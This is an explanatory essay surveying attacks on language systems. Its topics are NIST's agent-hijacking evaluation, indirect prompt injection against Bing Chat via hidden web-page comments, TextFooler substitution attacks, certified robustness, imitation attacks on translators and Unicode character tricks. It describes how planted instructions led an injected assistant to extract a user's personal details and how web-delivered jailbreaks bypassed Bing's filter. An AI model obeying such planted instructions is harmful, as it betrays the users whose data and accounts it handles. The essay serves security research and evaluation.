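# Finding new weaknesses in deployed language systems, and what it takes to call one secure

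## The claim that stronger attacks expose unknown weaknesses

A natural language processing (NLP) system is software that takes in human language and classifies it, translates it, answers it or acts on it. Examples include spam filters, online translators and automated fact-checkers, as well as large language models (LLMs), the text-generating programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals, and the products that companies build on them. Because some people have reasons to make these systems fail, developers and outside researchers attack them in advance. If the attacks fail, the developer tends to call the system secure, although it has been tested only against attacks that somebody had already thought of.

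*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a test that shows how badly such a sample can mislead. NIST staff tested an AI agent, a language model that can operate tools such as email and file storage, running on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used AgentDojo, an open-source test suite from ETH Zurich, in which the agent does a harmless job for its user and, along the way, reads an email or file containing planted instructions for a harmful one. The strongest existing attack got the agent to do the harmful job in 11% of cases, and the model ranked among the better ones at resisting. NIST staff and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks specifically for this model, developing them on a random part of the user tasks and measuring them on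 the rest. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The team had developed the new attacks in a simulated office, but they also worked in simulated travel, Slack and banking settings.

The logic behind the jump has nothing to do with language. Let $A$ be the set of all attacks open to a given attacker, $T$ the smaller set that the tester tried, and $s(a)$ the success rate of attack $a$. Then

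$$\max_{a \in T} s(a) \le \max_{a \in A} s(a).$$

A test measures how vulnerable a system is to the attacks that were tried, but anyone who relies on the system needs to know how vulnerable it is to any possible attack. A better attack can raise the measured figure towards the true one. Failed attacks cannot show how large the remaining gap is unless something else, such as a proof or a restriction in the surrounding software, rules out the attacks that nobody tried.

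### What an attack breaks

A claim that a system is secure means little unless it specifies what must not happen. Security engineers usually name three goals, and NIST (2025) sorts attacks on machine learning in much the same way. Confidentiality, which NIST calls "privacy", means that information reaches only those entitled to it. An email assistant violates it by sending its user's files to a stranger. Integrity means that the system's output serves its intended purpose and not the attacker's. A summariser violates it if hidden text in a contract makes it leave out an awkward clause. Availability means that users get timely and reliable service. A document attacks it by setting a chatbot to work on an endless task.

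A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use to break a stated goal, and an exploit is one input or procedure that uses it. People often confuse the two, but a developer who blocks an exploit may leave the vulnerability in place. In the agent test, NIST traces the weakness to how developers build agents, which combine trusted instructions and untrusted data in one input to the model. Researchers had described that weakness about two years earlier, so the new attacks were new exploits of an old vulnerability. The 11% figure had understated how much of the vulnerability remained. "Unknown weakness" can mean that a known vulnerability is more extensive than people thought, or it can mean a kind of flaw that nobody had described, which would be a much bigger discovery.

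The oldest kind of exploit in this field is the adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a model gets it wrong although the correct answer has not changed. NIST dates demonstrations against spam filters to 2004. Much of the later research used images, where an attacker can alter many pixels by amounts too small to see. Changes to text are visible because words are discrete units and a reader can see any substitution. A careless substitution also changes the meaning, so the model's new answer may be right, in which case the input is not an adversarial example. An attacker who rewrites text freely therefore needs more evidence that the correct answer has not changed than one who swaps a single word.

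With models that follow instructions, an attacker can often just ask for what they want, without subtly altering the input. A jailbreak is a user's own prompt that makes a model produce what its developer meant it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the system reads content that contains instructions and follows them against its user's intent. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the jailbreaker, who works against the model's designer, from the injector, a third party who works against the user, whose private data and accounts are at stake. The line between these attacks and adversarial examples is less clear. NIST's examples of adversarial text include a jailbreak in which the user draws a forbidden word out of keyboard characters. The chatbot refuses the plain word but responds to the drawing, though both requests mean the same thing.

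In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker leaves instructions on a web page, in an email or in a code file for someone else's assistant to retrieve, without ever interacting with the system directly. They attribute the weakness to retrieval, which blurs the line between data and instructions. The model receives both as text, so letting it read an untrusted page is close to letting a computer run an untrusted program.

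They tried this on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and on their own applications with mock email, search and memory tools. For Bing Chat, they hid the instructions in web page comments, which visitors don't see but the assistant's browser sidebar read. In one session, the assistant persuaded a test user to reveal a name and profession, then pressed the user to follow a link through which an attacker could collect the name. In another demonstration, it gave false summaries of search results. In the mock email application, a single message made the assistant forward the attack to the user's contacts. Bing Chat's filter ended the session when a user typed in a jailbreak prompt, but the assistant complied when such a prompt arrived through a web page.

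Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the vulnerability in a product that people were using, but they did not report success rates, so their work does not show how often an attacker could rely on it. Their results on GitHub Copilot, a code completion tool, are a reason for some caution, because the injections worked in small examples but were much less effective inside larger applications.

### What the attacker knows

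Whether a system is secure depends on who is attacking it. A threat model describes what the attacker wants, what they know, what they can change and what resources they have. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access.

- Full access, also called white-box access. The attacker can read the model's parameters, the numbers that training has set, and can calculate how a small change in the input would move the output.
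- Outputs with scores. The attacker can only send inputs, and gets back the model's probabilities along with its answer.
- Outputs only. The attacker sends inputs and sees the final label or text.

Both of the restricted levels are forms of black-box access, but an attacker who sees the model's scores learns much more than one who sees only its final decisions. Suppose a spam filter rejects two versions of a message, one with 99% confidence and one with 52%. The scores let the attacker tell which version to keep working on, which the label "spam" alone would not. An attacker can also get around both restrictions by training or downloading a surrogate model, attacking that with full access, and sending the results to the real target. NIST cites several studies in which separately trained models had learned overlapping boundaries between their categories, which would explain why such attacks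 often work on the target too.

The usual advice to testers is to assume that the attacker knows the system's design, meaning which safeguards it has and how they work. This assumption follows Kerckhoffs's principle, named after the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a cipher must stay safe even when the enemy has a full description of it, so that only the key needs to remain secret. Knowing the design is separate from having access. For example, an attacker may know that a detector screens every incoming email but be unable to see the detector's parameters.

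Nasr and colleagues combine the principle with ample computing power because they want to find out whether a defence works at all. They treat the amount of computation needed to break it as a separate question. They accept that computational difficulty can provide security, as in much of cryptography, which is safe only because breaking it would take more computation than anyone can perform. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours comes nowhere near that level of difficulty.

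A study described by NIST gives some support to the reasonable objection that real attackers seldom work so hard. It examined a commercial detector for phishing pages, the fake login pages that thieves use to collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of optimisation. This is decent evidence that crude methods are common, but much weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare, because a page good enough for the detector to pass it confidently would not have been in the sample.

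### How attackers generate new attacks

Most successful attacks on language models, according to Nasr and colleagues, come out of the same loop: propose, score, select, update. Take an attacker who wants a moderation classifier to label an abusive comment as harmless. The attacker proposes a batch of rewordings, scores each one by how close it brings the classifier to the label "harmless", and selects the best few. Then comes the update, in which the attacker changes the way of writing candidates in light of what worked, and the loop starts again. In symbols, the attacker is looking for

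$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x' \in C(x)} J(f(x')),$$

where $x$ is the original text, $f$ the target system, $J$ the attacker's score and $C(x)$ the set of changes that the threat model permits, for instance rewordings that keep the meaning.

Methods differ mostly in how they propose candidates and update. Gradient-based attacks use the model's internals to calculate which changes should help, then round the result to real words. Nasr and colleagues find them unreliable on text, because a small change of wording can shift a model's behaviour in large and unpredictable ways. In a reinforcement-learning attack, a second language model writes the candidates, and training adjusts its parameters so that it writes more like the ones that score well. A search-based attack leaves the writing model unchanged and improves the texts instead, by mutating those kept from each round. People can also follow the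 same process without a program. With images, gradient programs that need little computation overtook human attackers years ago. With language models, Nasr and colleagues judged in late 2025 that experts working by trial and error still routinely beat the automated attacks.

This gives "a stronger attack" a usable meaning. An attack gets stronger with more access, which makes the scoring more precise, or with more computing, which lets the loop run longer. GCG, a widely used gradient attack, tunes a suffix of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) over 500 steps, with 512 queries to the model at each step, or 256,000 queries in all.

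More computing also allows repeated tries. When NIST ran its attacks for five harmful tasks 25 times each instead of once, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every try had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly succeed, since $1 - 0.43^{25}$ is nearly 1. So the chance of success must vary widely between cases, with some attacks succeeding within a few tries and others failing nearly every time.

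Better search gets more out of the same number of queries. The remaining source of strength is fit, which means designing the attack around the particular defence it has to beat. Such an attack is called adaptive. NIST's jump from 11% to 81% looks like the effect of fit, but the team that wrote the new attacks also brought fresh human ingenuity, and the test did not separate the two. NIST staff, writing about competitions in which people attack real models, argue that real adversaries tailor their techniques to particular targets and defences, so an evaluation that never changes goes out of date.

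### The Oak Ridge proposal

An attacker with a language model can automate the proposing step for any kind of text. Srinivasan, Mahbub and Sadovnik (2024) propose this in *Advancing NLP Security by Leveraging LLMs as Adversarial Engines*, a short position paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In existing attacks on text classifiers, they argue, the altered text often reads as nonsense to a person, drifts from the style and intent of the original, and frequently fails on models other than the one the attack was built for. They argue that a large language model should do better on all three counts because it writes fluently in context and adapts to a new task from a few examples.

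They envisage a language model that generates candidates, receives feedback on how well these worked and refines them. The loop is familiar, except that a language model now writes the candidates. Besides reworded sentences, it could produce an adversarial patch (a passage that causes a wrong classification when inserted into harmless text) or a universal perturbation (a single change that works on many inputs). It could also aim for one chosen wrong label. Srinivasan and colleagues stress that the language model is a tool for testing classifiers and is not itself the target. Applying their claim to chatbots and agents goes beyond what they propose, though it is a natural extension.

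The paper reports no experiment. Its empirical support is earlier work by Wang and colleagues, who used language models to replace individual words, and everything beyond the single word is conjecture. The authors also hedge their predictions with "could" and "may" and attach no numbers to them. Put more flatly than they put them, the predictions are these:

1. Language models will produce attack text that people cannot tell from ordinary human writing and that keeps the original's intent.
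2. These attacks will work across different models and subject areas.
3. They will uncover previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some that current defences are ill-equipped to handle.
4. Developers who train classifiers on such attacks will get more robust classifiers, and the attacks will prompt better defences in general.
5. Researchers will have to reconsider what counts as an adversarial example and how they define robustness, and with that what they are willing to call secure.

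The list is useful in this form because its predictions can turn out to be false. The third prediction requires a new vulnerability, or at least evidence that an old one was far more open than anyone had measured. Another exploit that a developer can block within hours would not count. The fourth requires a classifier that holds up against attacks it did not meet in training. The fifth requires someone to change an existing test, or change what they claim based on its results, and a worse score on that test is not enough.

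Srinivasan and colleagues raise two concerns. Running large models as attackers may cost too much for some uses, and the attacks may overfit to certain models or datasets and stop working on others. The second concern contradicts prediction 2, and only experiments could settle which is right. They list alternatives in case the approach disappoints, including combining language models with older attack methods, and using formal verification to try to prove mathematically that a system has a given property.

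## Word-substitution attacks on text classifiers

TextFooler is a program that makes a text classifier change its answer by replacing a few words with near-synonyms. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) tested it on several neural networks, including BERT, a Google language model that had recently set the standard for text classification. TextFooler drew complaints that attacks on text classifiers often produce nonsense, and Srinivasan and colleagues made the same complaint several years later, in 2024.

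BERT had looked more robust than older networks, but TextFooler cut its accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%. That drop is evidence of a weakness only if the original labels are still correct for the altered reviews.

### How TextFooler works

Black-box access with confidence scores is enough for TextFooler, which goes through four steps.

1. Rank the words. The program deletes each word in turn and records how far the score for the correct label falls. If $X$ is the text, $Y$ its correct label and $F_Y$ the model's score for that label, the influence of word $w_i$ is
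$$I(w_i) = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i}).$$
If the deletion alone flips the label, the program adds the rise in the new label's score. It skips words such as "the" and "when".
2. Collect substitutes for the most influential word. These are up to 50 of its nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors, which places synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. The program keeps only those with the same part of speech.
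3. Check the sentence. A separate network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, converts the old and new sentences into vectors, and the program discards any substitute that moves the two too far apart.
4. Test what is left on the classifier. If some substitutes flip the label, the program takes the one that keeps the sentence most similar, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the substitute that hurts the correct label most and moves on to the next word.

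The ranking does much of the work. When Jin and colleagues had the program choose words at random and change the same share of them, BERT still got 68.3% of the short reviews right. With the ranking in place, the attack had these effects on BERT:

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (MR) | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
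| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| News topics (AG) | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |

An older type of network did even worse. Its accuracy on the long film reviews fell from 89.2% to zero after the attack changed 3.5% of the words.

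The fake-news row combines two attacks. Jin and colleagues found it easy to get a real article labelled fake but much harder to get a fake one labelled real, which is what a propagandist needs. The attacks also transferred poorly between models. Long reviews that had fooled BERT fooled an older network only about 15% of the time, so an attacker would usually have to query the real target, often hundreds of times.

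Jin and colleagues checked their output by having two native speakers label 100 altered film reviews and 100 altered sentence pairs, mixed in with the originals. The labels for altered and original text agreed for 92% of the reviews and 85% of the sentence pairs. The team also acknowledged errors, such as a sentence in which "shows" had become "testify".

### The same attack under stricter rules

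Attacks were difficult to compare at the time because each had its own code and test data chosen by its developers. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) rebuilt 16 published attacks in one open-source toolkit, *TextAttack*. They split every attack into four parts: a goal, a set of constraints on the altered text, a way of generating changes, and a search method. Researchers could then replace one part and keep the others fixed.

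TextFooler had reported higher success rates than an earlier attack, which used a genetic algorithm to breed altered texts over many generations. It was unclear whether TextFooler had a better search method or just looser constraints on the changes it could make. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a companion paper from the same University of Virginia group, tested both search methods under TextFooler's constraints. The genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of short film reviews and TextFooler's search on 91.1%. TextFooler was far more efficient, since the genetic search needed about 40 times as many queries, but its higher reported success rate had come from looser constraints.

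The team then asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved a passage's meaning. Morris and colleagues had set the threshold at 4, meaning "agree". TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. In half of TextFooler's texts, a grammar checker found more errors than in the original. One TextFooler attack that counted as successful changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "romantic" to "sappy" in a film review. The classifier's answer changed from positive to negative, but most readers would also judge the altered review to be negative.

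Morris and colleagues tested how often TextFooler would still succeed under stricter constraints. They kept its search method, used human raters to help choose much higher thresholds for word similarity (0.9) and sentence similarity (0.98), and added the grammar checker. The average rating for meaning rose to about 4, and the attack's success rate across five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

The constraints on meaning caused nearly all of that fall. Removing the grammar checker from the strict version barely changed its success rate, but removing the threshold for word similarity raised the rate on the long film reviews from 13.9% back up to 87.1%.

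Morris and colleagues concluded that models are "relatively robust" to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar, which goes somewhat further than the evidence. A similarity threshold strict enough to reject "baffling" as a substitute for "riveting" will also reject some good synonyms. The 5% to 15% is therefore better read as a lower bound on the share of texts that have a harmless-looking variant that fools the model. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) even made the opposite complaint, that the usual constraints were too strict, though it agreed that benchmark results were weak evidence about which search method was better.

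The same group also tested whether training on attacks makes a classifier safer, as Srinivasan and colleagues predict. When Jin and colleagues added TextFooler's output to BERT's training data, its accuracy under attack on short reviews rose from 11.5% to 18.7%. The re-evaluation repeated the experiment and found no significant change. The toolkit paper reported a larger effect from a different procedure, in which the attack keeps generating new examples against the model during training. A small classifier trained this way improved from 2.2% to 29.6% accuracy under TextFooler, and from 23.5% to 40.1% under a misspelling attack that was not used in training. However, its accuracy on ordinary text fell from 77.3% to 61.9%.

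### What readers make of the altered texts

Most of these human checks involved few judges and one or two attacks. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) had 378 participants and tested nine word-replacement attacks on film and business reviews. Each participant read a mix of original and altered reviews, said whether each was positive or negative, and guessed whether a computer had changed it.

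Participants correctly labeled 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the originals. They suspected a computer's involvement in 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals. The attacks account for about 17 points of the 28% error rate that Dyrmishi and colleagues stress, since participants also misread 11% of the originals.

In this test, people labelled 85.9% of TextFooler's texts correctly, which is not significantly different from the rate for the originals, although they suspected 61.5% of them. The low ratings for meaning in the earlier study are compatible with this result because participants in the two studies answered different questions. Readers can often tell that an altered review is hostile even when they can no longer tell what the reviewer disliked. If an adversarial example only has to leave the correct answer unchanged, most of TextFooler's film reviews qualify.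 This standard is harder to meet when the answer depends on detail. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the statement "a kid is running" follows from a sentence about a kid in a red hat, but it no longer follows if "kid" in the statement is changed to "girl".

BAE and CLARE, which blank out a word and have a language model fill the gap, had the worst results for validity. Readers labeled their texts correctly only 55.4% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A word that fits the gap may not mean the same as the original. For example, "terrible" fits "a ___ film" as well as "wonderful" does. Yet readers were less suspicious of this output than of TextFooler's. These attacks produced more natural text but lost more of the original meaning, which suggests that fluent language models may not solve both problems together.

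The suspicion figures may not reflect ordinary reading, because the questionnaire explained what a computer-altered text was and asked people to look for one. Someone skimming restaurant reviews is unlikely to read that carefully.

### Attackers who do not need to hide

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, objected to the assumption behind this argument, that attackers need to hide their changes. A spammer needs the spam to get past the filter and has no particular reason to make the alteration invisible. Their benchmark, Advbench, covers security problems of this kind, including spam, toxic comments and disinformation.

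*From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) had already argued that spammers and social media users were unlikely to use clever word substitution, because they would need to know the training data or the model's inner workings, or have unrestricted access to its predictions. Misspelling words or running them together takes no such knowledge, and people can still read the result. Such changes sometimes made RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, no more accurate than guessing. The crudely altered phishing pages that NIST describes are consistent with this argument.

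Which side is right depends on what the attacker needs from the reader:

- A person posting abuse needs the victim to understand it. An insult with scrambled spelling is still an insult, so Chen and colleagues are right that disguise is unnecessary here.
- A person sending a phishing email or planting a false news story needs the reader to believe it. Odd wording can ruin the attack even after the filter has let it through, so Dyrmishi and colleagues are right to count suspicion as failure.
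- A person submitting a plagiarised essay has to fool a checker and then a teacher, and Morris and colleagues use this case to show when grammar matters. They contrast it with a pirated document, whose readers know that somebody has altered it and do not mind.

In all of these cases, the content that the attacker wants to deliver has to survive. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that hate speech fails if no reader recognises it as hateful, even if it evades the classifier. The objection by Chen and colleagues therefore removes the requirement for natural-looking text from some threat models, but it does not justify attacks that change the meaning. The critics' position is compatible with this objection, since both Morris and colleagues and Dyrmishi and colleagues write that the right constraints depend on the use.

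### Language models as the source of substitutes

Later attacks used language models to write more of the altered text. *A Prompting-based Approach for Adversarial Example Generation and Robustness Enhancement* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that blanks out 15% of the words in a text and adds a short statement that points towards the wrong label. A language model fills the blanks, influenced by the statement, which the program then deletes. An antonym dictionary blocks outright reversals of meaning. The attack generates its candidates without querying the target.

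The new method succeeded 43.0% of the time against BERT on short film reviews. TextFooler succeeded 48.4% of the time when Yang and colleagues limited it to five substitutes per word, and over 90% with its usual 50. The new method was therefore no stronger on average, but about half of its successes were on reviews where the restricted TextFooler had failed. This modestly supports the idea that a new way of writing attacks exposes failures that an old one misses. However, these failures are further examples of a known weakness, which is that classifiers rely too heavily on particular words.

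Srinivasan and colleagues build on a paper that made a smaller change. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (Wang and colleagues, 2023) kept the two stages of ranking words and replacing them, but took the synonyms from a large language model such as ChatGPT. Synonyms drawn from word vectors often have the wrong sense for the sentence or the wrong tense, and Wang and colleagues expect a language model to make fewer such mistakes. Changing the source of synonyms was sensible, since Morris and colleagues had found that most of TextFooler's success came from its choice of substitutes. The change is much narrower than the "adversarial engine" that the Oak Ridge paper imagines.

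*Q-FAKER* (2025) addresses the problem of access with an attack that generates its text without querying the target, and tests it on four tasks from Advbench. It measures the quality of the altered text by its similarity to the original under the Universal Sentence Encoder, its fluency under a language model, and the increase in grammatical errors. These measures are easy to compute, but they are weak evidence on whether altered texts preserve the meaning and grammar of the originals, which researchers have debated since 2020. TextFooler filtered its texts with the same encoder, and human raters still doubted that they kept their meaning. Automatic grammar checks have a similar problem. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, a checker found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while people comparing altered texts with their originals reported new errors in 40.6%.

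### Proving that no substitution works

When an attack fails, a better search might still have succeeded, however the attacker finds substitutes. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) instead fixed the set of permitted substitutions in advance and proved, for particular texts, that nothing in the set could change the model's answer. This property is called certified robustness.

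Let a text $x$ consist of the words $x_1, \dots, x_L$, and let $S(x,i)$ be the set of words allowed in position $i$, including the original word. The permitted versions of the text are

$$B(x) = \{\tilde{x} : \tilde{x}_i \in S(x,i) \text{ for every } i\}.$$

If $\ell$ is 0 when the model $f$ gives the correct label $y$ and 1 when it does not, the worst case is

$$\max_{\tilde{x} \in B(x)} \ell(f(\tilde{x}), y).$$

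The model is robust on this text exactly when the maximum is 0.

Checking every version is infeasible even for a short text. A 20-word review with 8 substitutes for each word has 9 choices in each position, counting the original word, and so $9^{20}$ versions, or about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$. A computer that tested a billion versions every second would need about 385 years. The long film reviews that Jia and colleagues used had a median of $10^{31}$ versions.

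They got around this with interval bound propagation, which calculates limits on what the network can compute without running it on each version. A network represents every word as a list of numbers. For each number in the list, the method takes the smallest and largest values among the allowed words, which gives an interval. It then works out what interval can come out of each layer, given the intervals that go in. For a layer that computes a weighted sum $\sum_j w_j z_j + b$, where each $z_j$ lies between $l_j$ and $u_j$, the largest possible result is

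$$b + \sum_{w_j > 0} w_j u_j + \sum_{w_j < 0} w_j l_j,$$

and exchanging $u_j$ and $l_j$ gives the smallest.

Suppose a tiny classifier computes $2a - b$ and calls a review favourable if the result is above zero. The substitutions allow $a$ to vary from 0.3 to 0.6, and $b$ from 0.1 to 0.4. The result can be no lower than $2 \times 0.3 - 0.4 = 0.2$, so no combination of substitutes can flip the label, and there is no need to test each one.

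The intervals also contain combinations of numbers that no actual sentence produces, so the limits may be too wide to prove anything, even when the model is robust. Jia and colleagues dealt with this by training the network to keep its worst-case limit low as well as to classify ordinary examples correctly.

They then measured robustness from both sides on 1,000 long film reviews. The accuracy that remained after a genetic attack is an upper limit on the true figure, since a better attack might do more damage. The share of reviews with a proof is a lower limit. For one type of network, the results were:

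| Training | Accuracy under genetic attack | Accuracy with proof |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly substituted examples added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With the worst-case limit | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The attack results suggest that adding randomly altered examples made the second network considerably safer, but they do not establish it, because the true figure could be anywhere between 0.3% and 35.2%. For the third network, even the best possible attack within the permitted set would gain less than one percentage point. This guarantee came with lower accuracy on ordinary reviews, 81% compared with 89% after ordinary training.

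The method has not carried over easily to stronger models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds gave no usable result for BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers. The paper's own method certified 76.45% on the long film reviews and 90.58% on Yelp. The large language models that followed are much deeper than BERT, so plain interval bounds would be wider still. Jia and colleagues also left open whether their bounds could be useful for systems that produce text, such as machine translation systems.

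A more basic limit is the choice of which substitutions to permit. Jia and colleagues used a somewhat tightened version of the set from the genetic attack, whose output human raters later scored at 2.70 out of 5 for preserving meaning, so their set probably includes some changes that should alter the label. Extending the set to every synonym of a synonym would permit more such changes. When Jia and colleagues linked neighbouring words into chains, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary ended up in a single group, which contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

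The set $B(x)$ also leaves out most of the ways a person would say the same thing differently. Adding a word, dropping one, changing the order of two clauses or paraphrasing the whole sentence produces a text outside $B(x)$, and the proof does not guarantee how the classifier will label such a text.

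## Attacks on commercial translation and text-analysis services

Gradient attacks and the proofs by Jia and colleagues both need a network's parameters, which companies that sell translation or content moderation over the internet keep secret. A customer sends in text and sees only the resulting translation or toxicity score. Researchers have still found weaknesses in these services in two ways. One team trained a copy of the hidden model and attacked the copy. Others attacked the software that prepares text for the model, which took far less effort.

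### Copying a translator

Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, attacked the online translators of Google, Bing and Systran using only the translations, without any scores. The attacker first collects many ordinary sentences in one language, has the service translate them, and trains a new model, called an imitation model, on the resulting pairs. For English to German, they used about 4.5 million sentences.

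They measured quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the wording of a translation matches a reference translation. The copies came within 0.5 points of the originals:

| Service | BLEU of the service | BLEU of the copy | BLEU of the copy against the service's own output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.0 | 31.5 | 65.6 |
| Bing | 32.9 | 32.4 | 67.7 |
| Systran | 27.8 | 27.6 | 69.0 |

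For Nepali-to-English translation, which has little public training data, Google scored 22.1 and the copy scored 22.0, while the best public system scored 15.1.

The last column is the more relevant one, because an attacker needs a copy that makes the same mistakes as the original, and two translators can have equal scores while failing on different sentences. In trials on their own models, Wallace and colleagues found that two models trained on identical data from different random starting points scored 62.1 against each other. A copy scored 69.7 against its original, and 63.2 even when it had a different architecture and was trained on a different kind of text. Those trials used another language pair, so the comparison with the commercial figures is rough, but it suggests that the copies had picked up much of the services' particular behaviour.

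Wallace and colleagues estimated that the English–German data would cost $12,803 through Google's official interface and $6,000 through Bing's. They estimated that a program submitting the sentences to a free demonstration page could collect it for about $10 in computer rental. These figures exclude the cost of training the copy, and the $10 estimate holds only if the website allows millions of requests. Many public translation pages had no request limit at the time.

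### From the copy to the product

With full access to the copy, the attacker can use gradients. Let $e_i$ be the list of numbers that represents the token in position $i$, and let $L$ be a loss that falls as the attacker gets closer to the goal. Replacing that token with another, represented by $e'$, changes the loss by approximately

$$(e' - e_i)^{\top} \nabla_{e_i} L.$$

The program picks the 50 replacements with the lowest estimated loss, runs them through the copy, and keeps the one that lowers the loss most. It does this for every position and repeats the process until the attack works. Checking many candidates was critical because the estimate is often wrong. This fits the criticism by Nasr and colleagues that gradients are an unreliable guide on text.

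Wallace and colleagues tried two attacks on all three services. A flip changes a few tokens so that one word of the translation becomes a chosen wrong word. In one case, a one-token change to a plea for help in extreme heat led Google to give the temperature as 22°C. The other attack starts from a threatening sentence and replaces as much of it as possible while the translation stays the same. The result is gibberish that the service translates as a threat. They ran each attack on 200 sentences:

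| Service | Flips: success on the copy | Share of those that worked on the service | Gibberish: success on the copy | Share of those that worked on the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 87.5% | 22.0% | 88.0% | 17.5% |
| Bing | 79.5% | 12.0% | 90.5% | 14.5% |
| Systran | 77.0% | 23.0% | 91.0% | 11.0% |

Multiplying the two columns for flips gives success rates against the real services of about 19% of sentences for Google, 10% for Bing and 18% for Systran. An attacker who must corrupt one particular sentence will usually fail, but one who wants any embarrassing mistranslation can generate a hundred candidates and check each with a single query.

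Attacks built on the copy worked on Google about twice as often as attacks built on an ordinary translation model that the team had trained on public data. Attacks built on the ordinary model still worked 8.8% of the time.

The flip figures have the same weakness as the word-substitution results. A successful flip replaced 10% to 13% of the input tokens and turned a German word in the translation into its antonym. The rules stopped the program from simply inserting the antonym into the English, but Wallace and colleagues report no human check that the altered English kept its meaning, so some flips may be accurate translations of a sentence whose meaning had changed.

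Two further attacks avoid this problem because they work on almost any input. Adding one seven-token phrase to a sentence made Systran's translation almost unrelated to its translation of the original sentence. The BLEU score between the two translations was 5.46, compared with about 60 when seven random tokens were added. Another phrase made Bing drop the phrase and everything after it in 76 of 100 test sentences, so a writer could hide a message from anyone who relied on the translation. The team tested each attack on only one service.

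### The cost of misleading a copier

Wallace and colleagues also designed a defence in which the service words its translations to spoil the copier's training data. For each sentence, it generates 100 alternative translations and discards those that differ too much from its first choice. It then uses the gradients of ten models of its own to estimate which remaining alternative would push a copier's training furthest in the wrong direction. The service sends that alternative, or the original translation if no alternative would do much harm.

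They tested this on small German–English models, not on the commercial services. In one setting, the defended model's quality fell from 34.6 to 33.8 BLEU and the copy's from 34.5 to 32.7. Without the defence, 38% of gibberish attacks carried over from the copy to the original model. With it, 27.0% to 32.5% did, depending on how far the output was allowed to differ from the translation the model would otherwise have given. The defence makes the service's translations worse and requires more computing, because the service must produce and compare 100 candidates per sentence.

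Even a perfect defence against copying would not bring the rate at which attacks transfer to zero, because two models that the team trained on separate halves of the same data shared 11.5% of attacks. The tests may also overstate how well the defence works, since the copier did nothing to counter it. A copier who knew about the defence could look for ways to filter out the odd translations.

Wallace and colleagues reported the attacks and the defence to all three companies. They also recommended limiting free queries, which they expected to slow copying but not stop it. A translation service has to return translations, and others can use each one to train their own model, so keeping the parameters secret protects the service's model much less than it seems to.

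### Text that people and models read differently

Computers store text as numbers, and the Unicode standard decides which number stands for which character. By 2021 it covered 143,859 characters, some of which only control how the others appear. A screen obeys these controls, while a language model usually receives the raw sequence. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, exploited this difference in four ways:

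- Invisible characters take up no space on the screen. One placed inside a word can make a model read the word as two fragments.
- Look-alike letters, or homoglyphs, have different numbers but nearly the same shape. When the team replaced a Latin "a" in "paypal" with the Cyrillic one, Google Translate's Russian output was the word for "father".
- Reordering codes let Hebrew or Arabic sit inside English text. An attacker can use them to display characters in a different order from the stored one. In one example, a payment instruction showed account 1234 on the screen, but the French translation named account 4321.
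- Deletion codes such as the backspace remove a character from the display, but the model still reads it.

Each of these tricks was already known. Spam-filter developers had discussed invisible characters in 2018, after finding them in extortion emails. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) showed that replacing letters with visually similar ones substantially reduced systems' performance on various language tasks but gave human readers little or no trouble. Boucher and colleagues combined the tricks into one family of attacks and tested it on many kinds of language system.

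The team used a search program to place the hidden characters. It starts with 32 random placements, recombines them for up to ten rounds, and keeps those that change the system's output most. This takes a few hundred queries and no knowledge of the model. In the main experiments, the team allowed at most five changes per text, where one change means one invisible character, one swapped letter, one reordered pair or one deleted character.

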